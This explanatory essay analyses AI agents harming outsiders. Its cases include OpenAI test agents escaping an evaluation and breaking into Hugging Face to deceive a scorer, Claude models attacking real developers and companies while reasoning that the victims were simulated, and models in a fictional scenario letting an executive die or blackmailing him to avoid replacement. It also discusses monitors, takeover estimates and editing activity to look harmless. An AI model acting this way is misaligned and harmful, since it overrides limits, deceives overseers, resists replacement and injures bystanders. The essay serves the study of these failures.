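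Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on trade with parties nobody has met, which is the hardest part of these estimates to check. An AI might spare people because aliens it meets later could offer something in return, or because it suspects that it is in a simulation built to test how it treats them. It might also practise "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on us. Greenblatt put the chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so at 75%, provided that they took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, close to the original 85%, but Greenblatt accepts that they are linked. Without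 trade, only the 35% remains, and expansion looks far deadlier. Soares doubts that such deals are likely, and expects that most would involve storing copies of people and selling them to aliens, after a step that most of us would call death.

### Would people stand by?

In 2026 another critic of Greenblatt's estimates argued that people wouldn't just wait while factories made Earth uninhabitable. They would fight with whatever they had left, and the AI would either lose or kill them all to stop the resistance. The critic expects either few deaths or near-extinction, and estimates that a successful takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern, since most kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

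The comparison with airliners is weak, because we have records of many crashes and none of any takeover. The point about resistance is better, because once people try to stop construction that would have killed them as a side effect, the AI would be killing them to remove an obstacle, and it would gain much more from that than a month's head start. However, this assumes that people can still interfere. Greenblatt is describing AIs that already hold effectively all power, and they could probably move people into shelters even if they resisted.

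The same critic doubts that a rogue AI would be as rational as these calculations require. The critic argues that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into something like a delusion or a malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed itself, and without calculating how many galaxies it would lose by waiting a month.

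## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and the agents' reasons

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was a bystander with no part in the test. The agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could look for their motives in that record, which nobody can do with Ava or Consensus-1.

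### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI runs the test to find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills could be, so it turns off some of the safeguards it uses for customers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their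 report.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

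Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They thought Hugging Face might have records of other agents' attempts, which might show how the scorer worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed on the first day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did "all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". An AI that scores plans can go wrong by overestimating the gain, as these agents did, or by underestimating the harm, as with the cleaner behind the door.

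### Who the attack hit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had broken in. It reports that the agents had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, the keys and passwords its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

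According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and copied some private test data into public datasets.

Another victim was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The agents took control of an application the customer was running and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was unaffected. The agents also stored files in somebody's account at a third organisation, which OpenAI doesn't name. They broke into OpenAI's own research systems too, but OpenAI operated the agents, so it wasn't a bystander.

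As far as these reports show, nobody was physically hurt, and the damage was small compared with what 700 capable hackers might have done. This is only weak evidence that the agents restrained themselves. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents were also looking for information, and wrecking the servers that held it would not have helped them find it.

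OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents hacking without authorisation. It may not have been the first, since the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language.

### A break-in and an outage

The agents harmed Hugging Face as a means to an end. Their plan depended on searching the company's records and would have failed without them. As with the cleaner's key card, the agents needed the company's property but not the company. They used the Modal customer in the same way, because they wanted a computer with better internet access.

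A few days earlier, on 4 July, agents at OpenAI caused an outage as a side effect of using a shared internal service so heavily that it stopped working. The outage only hindered them. OpenAI's security team investigated, rebuilt the service and, without realising its importance, erased an earlier message board that agents had been using. The agents had to set up a new one on 8 July. The outage resembles the town's overloaded phone line, except that it mainly harmed the agents' operator.

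Some of the harm to Hugging Face was also a side effect. Agents used public datasets to pass information to each other, so copying private data into one could help the plan. But the agents on the message board gained nothing from strangers being able to read that data, or from the long hours Hugging Face's staff worked to repair the damage.

Obstacle removal is harder to find. The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, and one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. But hiding from people who might interfere is different from harming them so that they can't.

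### The reasons agents gave for joining

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, when recruitment peaked. The systems tagged each agent with every reason it seemed to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to a task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
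| Computers or credentials that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents averaged more than three tags each. When the AI systems had to choose one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions or records, and describes looking up answers as a primary driver of the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test in either case, and the two reasons are hard to separate because a record of somebody else's attempt could both contain an answer and show how the scorer treated it.

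None of the reasons is hostility. Nobody had asked the AI systems to look for hostility specifically, and none of the twelve searches that Wijk and colleagues ran on the full set of transcripts was about it. But the tags were meant to cover any motive the agents expressed, so they would probably have included a widespread wish to hurt Hugging Face.

There are better reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags closely. The AI systems that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the attackers, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. This could have made the agents' reasons look more innocent than they were. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

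Written reasoning can also leave out an agent's real reasons. The reasoning in this case is fairly informative, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and breaking rules. They apparently expected the scorer to see their actions but not their reasoning.

The agents' actions are also evidence against hostility. One of the message board's main organisers joined the attack partly because it hoped Hugging Face's computers were connected to the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. A hostile agent would have had a reason to stay and do damage.

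### Refusals and a veto

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF infra" means Hugging Face's computers. A few refused to take part. One concluded that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided to keep away from it. OpenAI quotes an agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't."

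Other agents took part in the attack but ruled out some actions. One had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It held back because of the ethical risks, and as far as Wijk and colleagues know, it never restarted or deleted anything. But it kept investigating Hugging Face with credentials it had no right to use.

One agent discovered that the computer it had taken over from the Modal customer could send email, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, so it asked on the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent, called 38148C, vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed. An agent of the same name found the credentials for the attack on Hugging Face.

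A polite email does less damage than a break-in, even if it comes from a hijacked computer, so agents trying to do as little harm as possible would have sent the email and left the servers alone. The veto more likely came from a learned rule against a recognisable kind of misconduct, which happened to cover writing to a researcher but didn't stop the agents from breaking into a company.

### How little the doubts changed

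Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Pressure from other agents could also end an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped to consider whether it should. "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", it wrote. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued, though the other agent had no more right to use Hugging Face's computers than it did.

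No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting was not its task. Others thought they had no way to reach anybody, but didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where most of the readers were busy with the attack.

This is recklessness in the looser sense, and the agents had often written down the warning signs themselves. One agent wrote "Could be risky" about attacking an unrelated company, and then "Yet goal solution."

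### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI's explanation begins with 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which none of its models had solved before the attack. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there.

Some of the 198 tasks are probably impossible, though others may just be very hard. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40% of the tasks, nobody could exploit the program through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not meant to give its agents impossible tasks.

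This matters because an agent chooses a harmful plan only if it scores higher than every harmless one. Suppose passing a task is worth 1 point to an agent, and breaking into a company gives it a 5% chance of passing. If the agent could solve the task honestly 90% of the time, the honest plan scores 0.90 and the break-in scores at most 0.05, so even an indifferent agent leaves the company alone. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, the honest plan scores zero, and the break-in scores higher unless the agent subtracts at least 0.05 for the harm. The same agent can therefore look harmless on hundreds of ordinary tasks and attack a bystander on an impossible one, with no change in its care weight.

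An agent could also have stopped and reported that the task was broken, but it had little reason to expect credit for that. OpenAI now says it is expanding the training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping were worth even 0.1 points in the example, an agent that cared nothing about the company would prefer it to the break-in.

Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The agents could have tried the flag they already had, and people who face an impossible exam question don't usually commit a crime to find out how it is marked. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than any OpenAI offers customers, which gave them time to exhaust the honest options and move on to worse ones.

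### Indifference, weak care or persistence?

Complete indifference would explain most of the attack. The typical agent wanted something that Hugging Face might have, and went to get it. The agents' reasons for joining did not include the company's interests, which is consistent with indifference, because an indifferent agent has no need to justify to itself the harm it causes.

It doesn't explain the refusals well, though. An agent that stayed out of the attack gave up what it saw as a chance to pass its test. The agent that refused to delete servers is a less clear case, because deleting them probably wouldn't have helped it. Even the refusals might have come from rules about unauthorised hacking, without any concern for people at Hugging Face. Such a rule can protect bystanders as well as care does, as long as the agent recognises that the rule applies and nobody persuades it otherwise.

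The agents may instead have cared about the company and its users but cared more about the task, which Thorstad calls swamping. Unlike the machine with the antidote, though, they had only a test score at stake. If the score outweighed their concern, either the concern was slight or they valued the score far more than most people would think reasonable.

Training may explain why the agents valued it so much. The internal model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that some of this training had rewarded the model for getting results by illegitimate means. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the timestamp. The agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the timestamp there. It received a reward,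 which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the model.

Persistence is therefore compatible with indifference. In the formula for scoring plans, persistence raises the value of success or removes giving up from the list of plans, while indifference sets the care weight to zero. We can't tell from a single attack whether the agents cared a little or not at all. To find out, researchers have to repeat a situation and change who would be harmed, as they did with Anthropic's Claude models after other incidents that year.

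The agents' treatment of each other is a clue to their reasons. Some ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One had to accept what another agent called "permadeath", the permanent loss of the program it was supposed to attack. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own attempts by looking at the flag, so they had little to lose. But others gave away useful discoveries, and the group persuaded one agent to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left.

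So at least some agents would give up progress on their task for other agents, though they rarely did as much for Hugging Face. That makes it hard to explain the attack entirely by an overwhelming desire to pass. The agents may have had different care weights for fellow agents and for outsiders, or training in teamwork may have taught them to cooperate with whoever was giving instructions. I think weak and uneven care, along with a few learned rules, fits the record somewhat better than a care weight of exactly zero, though that care was still far too weak to protect the company.

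### The safeguards that were missing

The agents ran without several protections that OpenAI uses for customers, including standing instructions that tell a model to stay within its task. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into outside systems during ExploitGym. In that test, the customer instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model could together make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer.

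If that result holds up, the model's readiness to attack was not fixed. But the instructions may only have made it more obedient, or more aware that breaking into other people's computers was forbidden, without making it care more about bystanders. Any of these changes would have protected Hugging Face about equally well, as long as the agents kept following OpenAI's instructions instead of each other's.

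Other safeguards aim to stop an agent whatever it cares about. OpenAI has AI monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

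People had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

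## Tests of whether a real victim changes what a model does

An agent that doesn't care about people should behave the same whether its victim is a real stranger or a character in an exercise, as long as the difference doesn't change its chance of success. Researchers can test this in an AI model by going back to the moment before an attack, changing one fact and seeing what the model does next. Several attacks by Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 gave them a reason to run such tests.

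### The software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to find a flag hidden in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

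In the worst run, the model chose a stranger's software project, submitted a malicious change to the code, and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when challenged, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the change and that AISI found no resulting harm. The plan depended on the maintainer's project, so the model was attempting harm as a means to its goal.

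Mythos 5 was inconsistent about whether the situation was real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model concluding that it was on the real GitHub, the website that hosted the project, "so the consequences are genuine". It continued the attack anyway, but it also called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had realized it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

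### Sixteen clarifications

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested how much the "personas" idea mattered. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications. Some were evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. Others stated outright that the attack would affect real people, or that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

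They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI simulated the responses of the websites and computers it contacted, so nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Separately, they stopped the model and asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether doing so was within the scope of the exercise.

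With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every trial, where "continued" includes preparing a further attack as well as carrying one out. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the maintainer was a real outsider and told the model to undo what it had done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

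A care weight of zero can't be the whole explanation for the result with 16 clarifications. It would explain why Mythos 5 continued the attack after being told that the maintainer was real. But another clarification stated that nothing in the exercise would ever use the maintainer's software, so the attack couldn't lead to the flag. An agent that cared only about the flag would have dropped the plan and looked for another way to get it. Mythos 5 was therefore also failing to act on the news that its plan no longer worked.

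The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of these trials. Over time, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking him or her would help with the task. The evidence it had found gave little reason for this change. Another model reviewed that evidence and judged that in 18 of 25 trials it pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

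Other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether anyone real would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

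### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave 15 kinds of argument that the researchers considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and it often inferred from the file that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This assumes that somebody had authorised the attack. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was fake, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

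Every invalid argument the researchers found from Mythos 5 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were just bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. It also made more of these mistakes than less capable Claude models did. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

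### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems during hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The exercise instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It instead identified two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness, used more loosely here than in criminal law, means tending to keep trying to solve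 the task even when this could lead to harm.

The most serious incident again involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security companies that check new software. Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter that company's live database.

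Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs that it was on the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. So the model could recognise the signs, but something about being in the middle of the task interfered.

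The next experiment comes closest to testing indifference. Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real. The model noted that the system might be real in about 11% of replays without these signs and 88% with them. It took the next step outside its exercise in about 45% of replays either way. In one replay, it wrote that the target looked real or was a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

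Mythos 5 changed its behavior only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. An agent with no objection to harming real people would have no obvious reason to do that, although a rule about staying within the exercise could lead to the same behavior as concern for people.

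### A company with the wrong name

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its exercise involved a fictional company, and after failing to find the flag there, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It knew the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part, so it downloaded users' data and deleted at least one account.

When Anthropic stopped Opus 4.7 and asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be in the company's systems. But when Anthropic then asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, the model always answered that it had none. Its own reasoning had raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

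Anthropic then replayed the incident with different additions.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Went further, such as changing data | Total that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

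These results don't establish that Opus 4.7 cared about permission and not about real victims. The second row is weak evidence for that, because the model already thought the company was real and the record added nothing new. The third row is more informative because Opus 4.7 nearly stopped doing damage once it had a sign that it was unwelcome, even though the sign came from the victim and not from whoever was running the exercise.

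### The models that tried to stop

The third incident involved an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down partway through the exercise, and the model went looking for it. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was in a complete replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

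The model may have backed off by luck. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when a fictitious name replaced the real one. Anthropic also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning. The model backed off every time when those words asserted that the situation was real, and never when they asserted that it was simulated.

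A real victim changed what this model did, but only when it concluded in its reasoning that the victim was real, which it usually didn't. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, it went ahead anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

In another experiment, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken down. In every replay from the point where its target disappeared, the model quit within four turns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal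 information.

An agent that has no way to stop may go on to harm someone even though it would have preferred to stop.

### Why one line worked when sixteen did not

A single plain statement that the system was real kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package in Anthropic's replays, but a set of such statements had no effect in AISI's replays. Another Anthropic experiment suggests a reason for the difference.

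Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read before its next action. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own work came in between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. The reminder was equally true and visible in each case, but the model's own activity made it less effective.

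AISI's clarifications were scattered through a summary that also contained notes on the attack and a list of next steps that still included it, whereas Anthropic's decisive line came in the most recent result. The model then had up to 50 turns to return to its plan in AISI's test, while Anthropic followed it for only five. Mythos 5 had already opened a fake account and contacted the maintainer in AISI's case, but was only about to commit to its plan in Anthropic's. AISI also counted preparation as continuing, while Anthropic's 0% refers only to the original route and leaves out the 22% of replays in which the model looked for another.

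Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But both groups found that a direct prohibition had a similar effect. It stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 AISI trials (88%), close to the 90% in Anthropic's most favourable condition.

### Four explanations

The experiments can help to separate four explanations, because each makes a different prediction about what should stop an attack.

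| Explanation | What should stop the attack | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model honestly believes it is in a simulation | Good evidence that the victim is real | Arguments it has already made for continuing |
| It reasons towards the conclusion it wants | Evidence too plain to explain away | Evidence that leaves room for doubt |
| It assumes it has permission | Learning that it has none | Learning that the victim is real |
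| It has no concern for the victim | A lower chance of success, or an order it is trained to obey | Any amount of harm to the victim |

An honest belief that the system was not real poorly explains Mythos 5's behaviour. If that belief had been the reason for the behaviour, the behaviour should have changed at least a little when the share of replays in which the model noted that the system might be real rose eightfold, but it did not. Honest belief better explains the behaviour of the internal model, which depended entirely on which belief Anthropic wrote into its reasoning. But that model's own belief was still suspiciously convenient, because it had judged only 31% of the evidence to point to the real internet, while fresh copies of it judged 66% that way.

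Motivated reasoning accounts for the one-sided mistakes and for how Mythos 5's answers changed with its situation. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, though it had learned nothing that justified the change. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. This suggests that some of its confidence was meant for whoever was watching.

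Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated, the translation contained some sign that the environment was real. These translations can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

In one exchange, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. For an agent with a care weight of 0.01, lowering the estimate this way would cut the penalty for harming one person from 0.0005 to between 0.0001 and 0.0002, without changing how much the agent cares.

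In every run of Anthropic's later simulations where a model did something severely harmful, it also treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. This counts against the idea that the models had no concern at all for people, because an indifferent agent wouldn't need an excuse to harm them. The excuses might still have another source, such as a habit of writing what a human reader would find acceptable.

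In many attacks, however, the models made no excuse. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacks in AISI's replays included any reasoning about real harm. In the rest, the models attacked without raising the subject, as either an indifferent or a distracted agent would.

The best explanation of Opus 4.7's behavior is that it assumed it had permission, but this is hard to distinguish from a lack of concern. A model that did not care about outsiders at all, but had learned to obey notices, would also stop when it saw one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give a model permission for an action and vary only how badly that action would hurt an outsider. Neither group did this in its replays.

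A similar difficulty arises whenever a model stops on learning that its victim is real. A real company outside the exercise is unlikely to have the flag, so a model pursuing only the flag would also stop. A cleaner test would use a victim whose property was equally useful to the model whether or not the victim was real.

No single explanation covers every case. Mythos 5 most plausibly had a weak concern about real victims, or a weak rule against attacking them, but its commitment to its plan usually overrode this, partly by distorting its view of the evidence. The other models seem to have had slightly more concern and a similar habit of not checking.

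### Did the newer models improve?

Both groups also built new simulated exercises to compare models. AISI used 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving someone.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Did something severely harmful (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
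| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and partly because the AI running its simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour. These rates don't show how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

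The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may be more willing to attack, so a test can overstate how harmful it would be in real life. A test can also understate the harm if the model thinks someone is testing its conduct and behaves well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of AISI's runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models would behave as well in a situation that didn't look like a test.

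Anthropic's best evidence for the other explanation comes from how it trained Mythos 5. During development, it tried adding exercises that taught the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks in which the only rewarded response was to accept failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

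This is stronger evidence than a comparison between released models, which differ in many ways at once. But Anthropic also measured the improvement in simulations, and a model trained on impossible tasks might also get better at recognising them. The two groups partly agree, since Anthropic is also cautious about how far its simulated results apply to the real world.

The table doesn't show steady progress. On Anthropic's test, the older Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful less often than either of the two newer models, so their improvement mostly reverses Mythos 5's unusually bad result. OpenAI's models got worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. However, in 89% of its runs GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it was getting were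 fabricated, so it is hard to know what it would have done to a real person.

An attack rate of zero can also be misleading. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back in AISI's test, they reasoned mainly that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's 0% rate may therefore reflect a lack of skill or opportunity, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like it could attack more often where attacking is easier.

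### The executive in the server room

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an earlier experiment by Anthropic, put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The model had a goal of serving American interests, and learned that an executive planned to replace it with a model that didn't share this goal. The executive was then trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. An automatic alert would bring help unless the model cancelled it. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs, leaving the executive to die.

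This is obstacle removal, because the model's plan to stay in place would have worked if the executive had never existed and would fail if he got out unharmed. Mythos 5 had no such reason to want the maintainer out of the way. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, such as the executive scenario's wish to avoid replacement, in the four incidents it assessed in September 2026.

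The difference also changes what we should expect from an indifferent agent. It has no more reason to attack a real maintainer than a fictional one, and attacking a real one may even be useless. But it has a much stronger reason to let the executive die if he is real, because a fictional executive can't replace the agent.

One result from the same paper fits that prediction. In a related scenario where the model could blackmail the executive instead, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Only a real executive was a threat, so the difference shouldn't be read as hostility towards real people. But these figures can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 simply behaved better when it thought somebody was checking.
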